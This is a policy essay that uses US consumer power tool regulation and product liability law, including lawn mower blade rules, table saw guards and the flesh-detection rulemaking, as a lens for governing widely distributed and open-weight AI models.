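# Lessons from consumer power tool regulation for widely distributed AI models

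## How US law handles dangerous consumer tools

Consumer product safety law in the United States covers what makers of household goods, such as lawn mowers and table saws, owe to people who are hurt using them. Congress and a federal agency write part of this law, and state courts have made most of the rest by deciding injury cases. The main statute, the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent agency with five seats that the president fills with the Senate's consent. One reason Congress gave was that products were so complicated, and their users so varied, that people often could not foresee the dangers or protect themselves. The CPSC has authority over almost any article people use at home, at school or for recreation, but not over cars, aircraft, food, drugs, pesticides or tobacco.

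A table saw and an AI language model are comparable because both are general-purpose tools, good for jobs the maker never listed, and ordinary people use both, often without training. The same abilities make each one useful and dangerous. A blade that cuts oak can also cut fingers, and a model that can explain how to secure a computer network can also help someone break into one.

US law provides three ways to control a dangerous tool. Before sale, the CPSC can set a standard that new units must meet, or ban the product if no feasible standard would protect the public. After an injury, the injured person can sue the maker, usually under state law. When a hazard turns up in goods people already own, the maker may have to recall them by offering a repair, replacement or refund. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts regulation, which is centralized, set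 in advance and based on aggregate data, with lawsuits, which injured people bring afterwards and all over the country. A regulator may not know enough about a new technology to write a sensible rule, and Sharkey values lawsuits because they uncover hazards and push makers to keep testing after sale.

### What the CPSC must find before it makes a rule

Section 7 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set performance requirements for a product or require warnings and instructions, but does not let it prescribe a particular mechanism. For example, the CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) proposed that a blade should cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching at one metre per second, and left manufacturers to decide how to meet that limit.

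Any such requirement has to be reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury". Congress defined "risk of injury" (death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness) but never defined "unreasonable", so most of the argument is about the findings that the CPSC must publish with a rule. Section 9, which the U.S. Code prints as *Procedure for consumer product safety rules*, lists them. Before it adopts a safety standard, the CPSC must find that:

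1. the rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury;
2. the rule is in the public interest;
3. the expected benefits "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs";
4. the rule imposes the least burdensome requirement that prevents or adequately reduces the risk;
5. where makers have already adopted and implemented a voluntary standard for the same risk, either that standard probably won't reduce the risk enough or too few makers are likely to follow it.

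The cost finding is fairly easy to make. Benefits need only bear a reasonable relationship to costs, and the CPSC's analysis must include those that can't be expressed in dollars. The "least burdensome" finding is considerably harder. A rule whose benefits are ten times its costs still fails if a milder requirement would adequately reduce the same injuries. An opponent can therefore defeat a worthwhile rule by persuading the CPSC or a court that a cheaper measure, such as a better label, would be adequate.

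Companies can also stop a CPSC rule that would bind them by writing a voluntary standard. If the CPSC opens a proceeding with an advance notice, it must invite anyone to submit an existing standard or a plan to write one. If the resulting standard will probably work and most makers will probably follow it, the CPSC has to end the proceeding and rely on it. The one real check is that the private body that writes the standard must have finally approved it; a promise to write one is not enough. There is a decent case for this arrangement, since manufacturers know their machines better than a small agency does.

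If the CPSC goes ahead, it publishes a proposed rule with a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. It then has 60 days after publication to take comments and either adopt the rule or withdraw it. It can extend the deadline for good cause, and its table saw proceeding ran years past the deadline. People harmed by a final rule can ask a court of appeals to review it, as the CPSC explains in its account of rulemaking.

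A safety standard applies only to products made after it takes effect. The CPSC can forbid makers to stockpile older designs before then, but the standard doesn't affect machines people already own. According to CPSC figures, cabinet saws, the heaviest kind of table saw, last more than twenty years on average. If a standard took effect today, older saws would still be in use into the 2040s.

### From negligence to strict liability

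For those older machines, and for every product the CPSC has never regulated, the main pressure on makers comes from lawsuits. In a negligence suit, the injured person must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care, which is hard because the maker holds the evidence of what it knew and did. Until the early twentieth century, injured people often could not sue at all, because courts let only the maker's direct customer sue. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) traces how that restriction ended and how courts then moved toward strict liability, under which the injured person need only prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

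The case that established strict liability for products in California, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), involved a power tool. The injured man owned a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe for home workshops, which his wife had given him. He was using it as a lathe when a large piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that weak set screws had let parts of the machine work loose, and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. A jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long, about ten and a half months, to give the notice required by sales law. The Supreme Court of California held that the notice rule did not bar his claim, because a manufacturer that puts a defective product on the market is liable for the injuries it causes even without a contract. The court wanted manufacturers to bear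 the cost of these injuries rather than "the injured persons who are powerless to protect themselves".

Other states followed quickly. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarise the law without binding any court, put the rule into section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Section 402A, reprinted in CALI's law school casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes the seller of a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user" liable for physical harm even if the seller "exercised all possible care". It applies only if the seller is in the business of selling such products and the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold".

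Courts found "defective" hard to define and came to sort defects into three kinds, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* defines in section 2 of its 1998 volume on products liability. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, such as an earth mover built without rear-view mirrors. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction, as with a telescope whose instructions didn't properly explain how to attach the sun filter. Manufacturing defects are easy to identify because a jury can compare the bad unit with a good one. With a design defect, every unit is the same, so the jury needs another standard.

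### The two tests for a design defect

American courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the design's dangers against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer.

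A hypothetical $200 drill press shows how the risk-utility test works. Over the machine's life, one buyer in a thousand suffers a serious hand injury, which costs $60,000 on average in treatment, lost wages and pain, so the expected harm is $60 per machine. A guard would prevent 60 per cent of those injuries, saving $36 per machine. It would add $25 to the price and slow down some jobs, which buyers would pay $5 to avoid, for a total cost of $30. Because that is less than $36, a jury applying the test should find the unguarded press defective. If the guard added $35 to the price instead, its total cost would be $40 and the unguarded press would pass.

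This calculation is close to the one for ordinary negligence. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a person is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Here B is $30, P is 0.0006 and L is $60,000. Clune notes that the drafters of the 1998 Restatement freely admitted they were moving back toward Hand's formula.

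Under the consumer expectations test, the costs and benefits of a guard hardly matter. Any buyer can see a drill press's spinning bit and knows it can injure a finger, so the press is about as safe as the buyer expects and probably passes with or without a guard. If the chuck came loose in normal use and threw the bit across the room, the press would fail, and the injured person wouldn't need to show what a guard would cost.

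Clune reports that some judges weigh the total costs and benefits of the product, while others weigh only those of the missing safety feature. The drill press passes easily under the first approach, since it gives its owner far more than $60 worth of use, but fails by $6 under the second.

The bigger dispute is over who has to prove how a design's risks and benefits compare. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California heard the case of a man who had jumped from a tipping construction loader and been hit by falling lumber. He blamed the lack of outriggers, seat belts and a roll bar. The maker answered that he had used the loader on ground too steep for it, and that seat belts would have slowed an operator's escape. The court let injured people win under either test. Under the risk-utility test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury,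 the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, because the maker knows what a safer design would cost. The jury may also judge the design with hindsight, so the care the maker took is no defence.

Section 2 of the 1998 Restatement, by contrast, counts only "foreseeable risks" and treats a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced them. Courts that follow it generally make the injured person prove the alternative. Suppose nobody has measured whether the drill press guard stops 60 per cent of injuries or 20 per cent, in which case it would save only $12. The missing evidence hurts the maker in a *Barker* court but helps the maker where the injured person must prove the alternative.

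States use different tests for whether a product's design is defective. Clune counts seven states that keep the consumer expectations test and sixteen jurisdictions that use risk-utility and require a reasonable alternative design. Five more states instruct juries on consumer expectations but still require the alternative. California now requires risk-utility when a case is too complex for jurors to decide without experts. Sharkey writes that courts have not widely adopted the alternative design requirement, which seems too strong given Clune's count of at least 21 jurisdictions out of 51. States may differ less in practice, since a survey Clune cites found that injured people nearly always offered evidence of a safer design even where they didn't have to, presumably because juries find it persuasive.

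### Hosted models, open-weight models and who is who

For AI, a provider's control depends largely on who holds the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. What such a model does depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and people use the model over the internet. The provider can watch for abuse, filter requests and answers, cut off a customer, or quickly change the model for everyone. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them.

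This changes which safeguards can work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of closed models combine training, content classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs), and enforcement of their usage policies.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of closed models combine training, content classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs) and enforcement of their usage policies. Much of that is lost once the weights are public. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can trivially disable an open-weight model's external safeguards, such as content filters, and tamper with the model however they like. It also says that open-weight models decentralise power and help safety research, and that the advanced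 ones are only several months behind the best proprietary models.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge notes to write them in the house style. The same technique can change what a model refuses to do. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from work after the initial training, including refining models for specific tasks. In that sense, fine-tuning is a normal use of the product, like fitting a different blade to a saw, and a court could hardly call all of it misuse.

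The developer trains the model, a deploying business builds it into a product such as a customer service assistant, and the user types the requests. One company can fill two of these roles. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a suit over the death of a fourteen-year-old user. The complaint describes a company that ran both the language model and the chatbot app built on it, with Google supplying cloud computing. Users could also shape the product by writing names and descriptions for their own chatbot characters.

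When separate parties fill these roles, courts have to divide responsibility among them. Sharkey would let courts treat a model developer like the maker of a component part, who can be liable for a defective component even when another company sells the finished product. She suggests, for example, that the developer of an image generator may have a duty to warn or build in safeguards after learning that people downstream are fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material. Section 402A fits her argument poorly for open-weight models, because strict liability depends on the seller expecting the product to reach the user without substantial change, and a developer who publishes weights expects people to change them.

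## Blade guards on lawn mowers and table saws

Makers of lawn mowers and table saws, like developers of open-weight models, have to expect users to alter the product, because many owners take the guards off. Walk-behind mowers and table saws present the same hazard, a fast blade that a hand or foot can reach. A federal rule in force since 1982 makes protection part of how the operator runs a mower. Table saw makers follow a voluntary standard that requires a well-designed guard, but the owner can remove it.

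### What the mower rule requires

In the late 1970s the blades of walk-behind mowers injured about 77,000 Americans a year, and the injuries cost about $253 million annually, not counting pain and suffering. In 1973 the industry's trade association, the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute, petitioned the CPSC to adopt the industry's voluntary standard as a federal rule. The CPSC opened a proceeding but declined to adopt that standard, and chose Consumers Union, a consumer group, to draft one instead. The 1975 draft covered thrown stones, burns, electric shocks and overturning as well as blade contact. The CPSC later narrowed the project to blade contact and issued the rule in February 1979. *Southland Mower Company et al. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), the Fifth Circuit's review of the rule, recounts this history.

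The most important requirement is a control on the handle, usually a bar, that the operator must hold for the blade to turn. The amended rule, printed in the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2015), requires the blade to stop completely within 3.0 seconds of release. Restarting it takes a second, separate action, so brushing against the bar can't start the blade. Many injuries happened when people left the handle to clear a clogged chute or empty the grass catcher. The control stops the blade when they let go, even if they forget the danger.

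The CPSC based the three-second stopping time mainly on four studies that timed people moving from the handle to the blade. The CPSC's own medical office tested five people, who took an average of 2.81 seconds by the direct route at a casual pace and 1.79 seconds in a hurry. Someone in a hurry can still reach a moving blade, which the CPSC accepted because a faster stop would have cost more.

The held control does not protect an operator who slips and slides a foot under the mower with both hands still on the handle. The rule covers that case with a foot probe, a foot-shaped block that a tester pushes under the back of the mower across a 120-degree arc. The mower fails if the probe enters the blade's path. The shields that keep the probe out must also survive a 50-pound pull for ten seconds, and must pass over a shallow dip and a raised strip 0.6 inches high without stopping the mower. Shields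 that swing open for an attachment, such as a grass bag, must either spring back when the attachment comes off or prevent the blade from running until someone closes them.

Every mower must carry a label with a drawing of a blade cutting into a finger and the words "DANGER, KEEP HANDS and FEET AWAY". Even reel mowers, which are exempt from the other requirements, must have the label.

### What the mower rule cost

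The CPSC expected the rule to add $35 to the price of a mower, or $4.40 for each year of an eight-year life. With 77,000 injuries a year and about 40 million mowers in use, an owner's annual chance of a blade injury was roughly one in 520. An average injury cost $3,300, so the expected cost was about $6.35 per mower per year. The CPSC thought the rule would remove 83 per cent of that, or $5.30, leaving the buyer about 90 cents a year better off even without counting pain and suffering.

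The manufacturers objected that only an eighth of mowers would be replaced each year, so after one year the average injury cost per mower would have fallen by only 70 cents, while buyers were paying $4.40. The Fifth Circuit recognized that this comparison was mistaken, because the 70 cents is an average across all mowers, including millions of old ones that are as dangerous as before and whose owners have paid nothing. Only people who buy a new mower pay the $4.40, and they get the full $5.30 of protection from the first day.

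The two main requirements contributed very differently to the 90-cent margin. The CPSC found that the foot probe and shields would cost about $22 million a year and save $46 million in injury costs, while the blade control would cost $167 million and save $165 million. The blade control was the most important part of the rule, but it only roughly broke even on measured costs, so the case for it depended on sparing 46,500 people a year the pain of a blade injury. That is a good reason, but it left the blade control open to attack on price, especially for cheaper mowers. The CPSC expected the rule to raise the price of a gasoline push mower with a pull cord by about 30 per cent, against 7 per cent for a self-propelled mower with power restart.

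### Southland Mower and the change by Congress

The manufacturers challenged the rule in court as too strict. A consumer advocate, John Hayward, challenged it as too lax because he wanted the blade to stop in two seconds or less. The Fifth Circuit upheld nearly all of the rule. It let the three-second limit stand, holding that a standard need not protect everybody and that the CPSC could consider the cost of a faster stop. The manufacturers also argued that the blade-stop requirement was in effect a design rule, since few mechanisms could meet it. The court disagreed because a manufacturer could stop the engine, disengage the blade with a brake and clutch, or invent another mechanism.

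To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, the court weighed the severity and likelihood of injury against the burden on makers and buyers, much as Learned Hand's formula does. Under this test, even a remote risk can be unreasonable if the injury is terrible and the remedy is effective and cheap, as the same court had said of a one-in-ten-million risk of paralysis in an earlier case about swimming pool slides.

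Only the foot probe requirement at the discharge chute, where the cut grass comes out, failed this test. Foot injuries are serious, but the court did not think them grave enough to justify a rule against a very unlikely accident. The CPSC's evidence was a single chute injury among 36 foot injuries, and the 36 weren't a random sample. The court struck down the requirement even though the industry's voluntary standard included a probe of the chute, because a private standard doesn't prove that a hazard is real.

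The court required less evidence for measures that make an accepted remedy work. Of the 102 blade injuries that the CPSC investigated in depth, only two involved a foot reaching the blade past a broken or missing rear shield. Those two injuries alone would not have justified a strength test for shields. But the manufacturers conceded that rear shields were necessary, and the court thought it obvious that a necessary shield should stay attached. It also reasoned that weak shields would cause most injuries after the rule had put a shield on every mower, so it made no sense to wait for those injuries before requiring the test.

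The dispute most relevant to table saws was over the test with the dip and the raised strip. The CPSC wanted the test partly because owners remove shields that catch on bumps, as letters from consumers and engineers confirmed. The manufacturers replied that owners who remove a shield have chosen the risk, and that the CPSC should respect their choice. The court rejected this because Congress meant the CPSC to count injuries from foreseeable misuse. An informed choice can still make a risk reasonable. For example, people buy sharp knives knowing that they cut, and a knife too blunt to hurt anyone would be useless. But nothing showed that mower owners understood the danger of the blade nearly as well. The court kept this question separate from "assumption of risk", the argument in injury suits that a person who knowingly accepts a danger can't recover damages for it.

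The CPSC had also worried that if releasing the control bar stopped the engine, some owners would find a way to keep the bar down so they didn't have to pull the starter cord after every pause. The original rule therefore allowed a mower to stop its blade by stopping the engine only if it had a powered restart. Makers of pull-cord mowers had to add a clutch that stopped the blade while the engine kept running. In its findings, the CPSC listed engine stop with manual restart among the alternatives it rejected as infeasible or less effective.

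In 1981 Congress overruled the CPSC on this point. Section 1212 of that year's Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act directed the agency to permit pull-cord mowers that stop the engine along with the blade, if the starter is within 24 inches of the top of the handle or a foot shield surrounds the mower. A starter near the handle keeps the operator away from the blade while restarting. Congress kept the held control and the three-second limit, but it brought back an inconvenience the CPSC had tried to eliminate, having to pull the cord after every stop.

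### What happened to mower injuries

The best evidence on the rule's effect is *Labeling and performance standards for product safety* (1996), published in *Managerial and Decision Economics*. It reports that the three-second blade stop reduced injuries and that the label had no measurable effect. Congress had loosened the blade-control requirement in its dispute with the CPSC, and the looser version still reduced injuries. Some owners may have defeated the control because the starter cord annoyed them, but evidently not enough to cancel its benefit. A brake and clutch might have prevented more injuries.

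The raw injury counts fell by more than the rule can explain, so they are a poor measure of its effect. The CPSC's 1979 announcement, *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers*, put blade contact at 64 per cent of walk-behind mower injuries, which implies about 120,000 injuries a year from all causes. The CPSC's *Lawn Mower Safety* gives 37,000 hospital-treated injuries for 1986. The CPSC expected the rule to prevent about 60,000 injuries a year once every mower complied. If mowers last eight years, only about half of those in use by the end of 1986 would have been built under the rule, so the rule alone should have left about 90,000 injuries a year. The two counts probably covered different things. The earlier one may, for instance, have included people who never went to a hospital. The CPSC has said that the rule substantially reduced mower injuries. The 1996 study supports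 the direction of that claim, but the raw counts can't show how large the reduction was.

### The guard, the riving knife and kickback

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a slot in a flat table, and the operator pushes the wood into it by hand. The main dangers are touching the blade and kickback. Kickback happens when the two cut halves of a board close up behind the blade and pinch it, and the blade throws the wood back towards the operator. The wood can hit the operator, who can also lose control of the board while a hand is near the blade.

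Until 2007, table saws sold in the United States had a single guard unit that dealt with both dangers. A hood covered the blade, a flat metal plate behind the blade called a splitter kept the halves of the board apart, and spring-loaded barbs dug into the wood if it started to move backwards. The splitter held up the hood, so anyone who removed the splitter lost the other protections too. According to the CPSC's *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019), people usually removed it because it stood taller than the blade and blocked the wood during dadoes and rabbets, which are common cuts that make a groove in the board without cutting through it.

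The modular guard, which reached the market in 2007, fixed much of this. It replaces the splitter with a riving knife, a curved plate that sits close behind the blade, rises no higher than the blade and moves up and down with it. The riving knife can stay on during a groove cut because the wood passes over it. The hood and the barbs attach to the knife separately, so an owner can take off the hood for one job and still have protection against kickback.

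Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that writes safety standards, introduced the requirement to fit this system. Its standard for stationary electric tools, UL 987, dates from 1971, and the 2007 edition required modular guards on table saws from January 2010. UL then moved towards international standards, publishing UL 62841-3-1 for table saws in 2016 and removing the table saw section from UL 987 in 2019. The new standard has essentially the same blade guard requirements. Each saw must have either a guard mounted on the riving knife or one that hangs over the blade from an arm. A guard on the riving knife must have openings that let the operator see the cutting edge, and must keep a test probe away from the blade.

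No statute requires manufacturers to follow either standard, but CPSC staff reported in 2019 that virtually all table saws sold in the United States had modular guards by January 2010. If so, weak compliance can't explain what happened next.

### Twelve years of flat injury numbers

Table saw injuries stayed about the same after modular guards were required. In its 2023 proposal, the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated from a sample of hospitals that 30,100 people went to emergency rooms after touching a table saw blade in 2010, the first year of the requirement, and 30,000 in 2021.

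| Year | Blade injuries treated in emergency rooms | 95% confidence interval | Saws in use (millions) | Injuries per 10,000 saws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 24,000–36,200 | 8.7 | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 25,100–36,500 | 8.3 | 37.2 |
| 2020 | 34,600 | 27,800–41,300 | 8.8 | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 24,100–35,900 | 10.0 | 29.9 |

CPSC staff found no significant trend in the annual injury figures. The straight line they fitted had a p-value of 0.44, meaning that if the true trend were flat, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep 44 per cent of the time. For injuries per 10,000 saws, the p-value was 0.86. Staff also found no significant trend in amputations, hospital admissions, or finger and hand injuries when they looked at each separately. Most of the injuries are cuts, but about one in ten was an amputation in a 2017 survey of emergency-room cases.

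The flat trend is still consistent with a modest improvement, because each annual estimate is uncertain by about 20 per cent either way. The rate per saw also depends on an estimate of how many saws are in use, and the sharp drop in 2021 comes partly from a one-year jump of 1.2 million in that estimate. But if the guards fitted to nearly every new saw for more than a decade had prevented most blade injuries, the data should show a decline.

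### Why people take the guard off

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) thinks the modular guard is better than the old one, but that people still remove it for much the same reasons, either to see the blade or to make a cut the guard won't allow. Some of its evidence comes from the manufacturers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute, which analysed 299 table saw accidents from 2007 to 2015. In 35 per cent of them the saw had come with a modular guard, and more than half of those users had taken it off before they got hurt. The CPSC's 2017 survey found that most injuries happened on saws with no guard fitted. Injured owners of modular guards had apparently removed them about as often as injured owners of the old kind.

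These figures show that removal is common among injured people, but they don't show how much protection a fitted guard gives. That depends on how often all users, including the uninjured, work without a guard, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose half the injured people had removed their guards. If half of all cuts were made without a guard, an unguarded cut would be no more dangerous than a guarded one, but if only a fifth were, it would be four times as dangerous. Similarly, the 35 per cent figure would need comparing with the share of all saws that had modular guards at the time.

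The CPSC's trend analysis also did not account for changes in how people use their saws. If owners spent more hours at the saw in 2021 than in 2010, a flat injury count could hide a lower risk per hour. As with mowers, slow replacement of old saws delays any benefit, especially for cabinet saws, which last a long time. The new guards may also have spread more slowly than the CPSC believed. Its staff said that virtually all new saws had them from 2010, but the Power Tool Institute estimated that in 2017 only 80 per cent of bench saws (the light, portable kind), 33 per cent of contractor saws and 25 per cent of cabinet saws came with modular guards and riving knives.

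CPSC staff combined the injuries in the 2017 survey with estimates of how many saws of each kind people owned, and estimated that the risk on a saw with the old guard was about seven times as high as on one with a modular guard. If that were right, the voluntary standard would be a great success, but the result would be hard to reconcile with the flat trend in injuries. If half the saws in use had modular guards with a seventh of the risk, total injuries should have fallen by about 43 per cent, from 30,000 a year to roughly 17,000.

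In the CPSC's 2019 update, staff said they could not explain the conflict between the sevenfold figure and the flat trend in total injuries. They suggested that the estimates of saws in use might be wrong, or that owners of old and new saws might differ in age or in how much they sawed. They recommended a second injury survey and a survey of saw users, which could have settled much of the question. The 2023 proposal relied on the flat trend, which seems the sounder evidence because, unlike the sevenfold figure, it doesn't depend on a guess about who owns which saw. A smaller benefit from modular guards remains quite possible.

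### Protection the user can take off

A mower's blade turns only while the operator holds the control bar, so even an operator who pays no attention to safety is protected again every time they take hold of the handle. But once a table saw's owner removes the guard to cut a groove, every later cut is unguarded until someone stops work to put it back.

People may reject a protection even when it is built into the controls. The Fifth Circuit cited 1970s cars that would not start until the driver fastened a seat belt. Drivers hated the system, and a high percentage bypassed it. In 2003, riding mower makers adopted a voluntary standard under which the blades stop when the mower goes into reverse, because drivers were backing over small children. The standard also lets makers include a button to override the feature. *Spinning blades broken bodies and danger by design*, an article in the workplace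 safety magazine ISHN, reports that many makers did so and the accidents continued. The control on walk-behind mowers seems to have lasted because it takes so little effort from operators, whose hands are on the handle anyway.

A table saw is harder to protect in this way. In principle a maker could wire the saw so that it would not run without its guard, much as a mower's hinged shield can block the blade. But a mower's shields don't interfere with its one job, while some of a table saw's many jobs are impossible with the guard on. Wiring the saw this way would rule out those jobs, and adding an override switch would create the same problem as on the riding mower. Versatility creates a similar difficulty for AI models whose users can remove the safeguards.

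A control that stops the blade when released would also do little to prevent table saw injuries. It protects mower operators because they often got hurt after letting go of the handle, but table saw users get hurt while cutting, with both hands on the wood and the motor running normally. Built-in protection for a table saw has to work at the moment a finger reaches the blade, whether the guard is on or off. The company SawStop has sold saws that do this since 2004.

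## The rule that would have required flesh detection on table saws

SawStop began making saws because no other manufacturer would license its invention. Robert Adler, a CPSC commissioner who favoured the rule, told the story in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (2017). In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, wondered whether a saw could stop its blade quickly enough to save a finger. He built a prototype, tried it on hot dogs and then on his own finger, and needed only a band-aid. The law firm Patterson Belknap (2015) reports that SawStop began showing the prototype in August 2000. Several years of licensing talks failed, and in November 2004 Gass and two colleagues started selling their own saws.

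On 15 April 2003 Gass, David Fanning and James Fulmer petitioned the CPSC for a rule under which a table saw could cut a person no deeper than an eighth of an inch (3.2 millimetres) when a hand approached the blade at one foot per second. The proposed rule set a performance requirement without specifying a mechanism, which fit the CPSC's legal powers. But the petitioners held patents on the only mechanism then known to meet that requirement.

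The CPSC took more than twenty years to decide. It granted the petition on 11 July 2006 and lost its quorum four days later, according to *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report* (Israel, Baumann and Baxter, 2016), a market study for the agency. It did not publish an advance notice until October 2011. In April 2017 the commissioners voted 3–2 to propose a rule, and in October 2023 they voted 3–1 to publish a revised proposal. Most of the public comments were hostile, and about 66 of the 437 that the CPSC received on the 2017 version supported a standard.

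### How the saws detect a finger

The CPSC calls the technology active injury mitigation (AIM). An AIM system detects a body part at the blade and stops or retracts the blade within milliseconds. The agency's 2017 and 2023 proposals describe three such systems.

A SawStop saw puts a small voltage on the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a hand changes it noticeably because the human body conducts electricity and stores some charge. When the electronics detect the change, a brake jams an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops in less than five milliseconds, and its momentum carries it down towards the table. The owner then needs a new brake cartridge, for about $95, and a new blade, for $30 to $90. From its cartridge sales, SawStop estimated that the brake fires about once in nine years of use.

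Bosch's REAXX saw, which the company sold briefly in the United States, fires a small explosive charge that drives the blade below the table. This doesn't damage the blade, and each $100 cartridge works twice.

The Austrian company Felder tried to prevent contact with the blade altogether. Its saw creates an electric field around the blade and senses a hand moving through the field. Two strong electromagnets hold the blade's shaft in position. When the saw detects a hand, it reverses their polarity, so they repel each other and throw the blade under the table. Felder offers this system only on its most expensive sliding saw, a large panel-cutting machine that costs more than $25,000.

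Aluminium and very wet wood also conduct electricity and can set off SawStop's brake, so the saw has a bypass mode that switches the detection off. The detection comes back on whenever the user restarts the saw, whereas a blade guard that has been removed stays off until someone refits it.

### The test and the reason for 3.5 millimetres

To test a saw, CPSC staff used a block of conductive rubber, wired to a circuit that imitates the electrical properties of a human body. A motorised arm pushed the block into the spinning blade at one metre per second. Under the 2023 proposal, the blade would be at its full height, where staff had measured the deepest cuts, and the saw would pass if it cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the block. At one metre per second, a finger travels one millimetre in a millisecond, so the saw has roughly 3.5 milliseconds to detect the finger and move the blade away.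 The petition had proposed a slightly lower limit on the depth of the cut, tested at less than a third of the speed.

The 3.5-millimetre limit came from research by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which put the boundary between a simple cut and a complex one at 4 millimetres below the surface of a finger. Shallower cuts generally heal without complications, while deeper ones can damage nerves and arteries and require surgery. The CPSC subtracted half a millimetre, the approximate thickness of the outer layer of skin, because the rubber block represents only the flesh beneath it.

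Staff ran the test 11 times on a SawStop jobsite saw and 11 times on a Bosch REAXX, varying how much charge the simulated body could hold. The SawStop's cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep and the Bosch's were 1.8 to 2.5. Both saws passed every time, by at least 0.7 millimetres. Staff later tested SawStop's 68-pound compact saw in the hardest electrical setting, and it also passed.

The Power Tool Institute objected that a test speed of one metre per second was too slow, since faster approaches cause worse injuries. The CPSC cited evidence that hands rarely approach the blade at more than 0.37 metres per second, and it found that the depth of the cut increases linearly with speed, so testing at other speeds would add nothing. The evidence on hand speed came from a submission by Gass, who had an obvious interest. The finding on cut depth is sound for the SawStop saw that staff measured,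 but another company's system might slow down or fail differently at higher speeds. The CPSC conceded that above one metre per second a saw might not prevent injuries that need extensive treatment, though surgeons might still be able to repair the finger.

Manufacturers also doubted that a light, cheap saw could withstand the shock of braking. Staff added aluminium framing and a SawStop brake cartridge to a 33-pound battery-powered saw, then triggered the brake by remote control. The blade stopped, and the saw jumped about an inch without damage. This is decent evidence that a small saw can survive the brake. But staff had not built a small battery saw that could detect a finger.

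A UL requirement could have made a federal rule unnecessary. UL spent almost five years developing a performance test for flesh detection, and in 2015 and 2016 it voted on proposals to add the requirement to its two table saw standards, with a limit of a 4-millimetre cut at one metre per second. CPSC staff wrote in support both times, but both ballots failed. Adler reports that industry participants voted overwhelmingly against the proposals. In 2017 UL published its procedure as a recommended practice, which manufacturers could ignore. The guard requirement remained the only voluntary standard in force, and the CPSC judged it inadequate.

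### What the rule would have cost and saved

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated in its 2023 proposal that 49,176 people a year needed medical treatment after touching a table saw blade. About 26,500 went to emergency rooms, and most of the others to clinics or doctors' offices. The CPSC put the cost of these injuries at $3.97 billion a year, or about $80,650 each. Amputations made up 9 per cent of the injuries and 55 per cent of the cost. Medical bills and lost work accounted for 31 per cent of the total cost, and pain and suffering, which the CPSC valued using jury awards in product liability cases, accounted for the other 69 per cent.

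The CPSC expected the rule to prevent those 49,176 injuries or make them milder, and to produce net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Prices could rise by $285 to $700 for bench saws and by $450 to $1,000 for larger saws. The cheapest bench saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more.

A break-even calculation shows why the net benefits came out so large. About 10 million table saws were in use in 2021, so 49,176 injuries a year is 0.49 per cent per saw, or 4.9 per cent over an assumed ten-year life. If flesh detection adds $285 to the price of a saw, it breaks even when it saves $285 ÷ 0.049, or about $5,800, for each injury that would otherwise have happened. If it adds $700, it must save about $14,300. Both figures are undiscounted, so a dollar saved in the tenth year counts the same as a dollar today. The CPSC estimated the cost of an injury at $80,650, more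 than five times the higher figure. Even at $700, flesh detection would therefore be worth its price if it removed only 18 per cent of the cost of an average injury, and the CPSC assumed it would remove 90 per cent.

The example is rough in two ways that nearly cancel out. The injury count comes from 2017, when the CPSC estimated only 8.2 million saws were in use, so the risk per saw was higher, about 0.60 per cent a year. But replacement brakes and blades cost a bench saw's owner about $118 over ten years. With both corrections, the break-even range becomes about $6,700 to $13,600.

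The CPSC also puts the life of a bench saw at ten years. Its estimates for all three kinds of saw, discounted at 3 per cent a year, were as follows.

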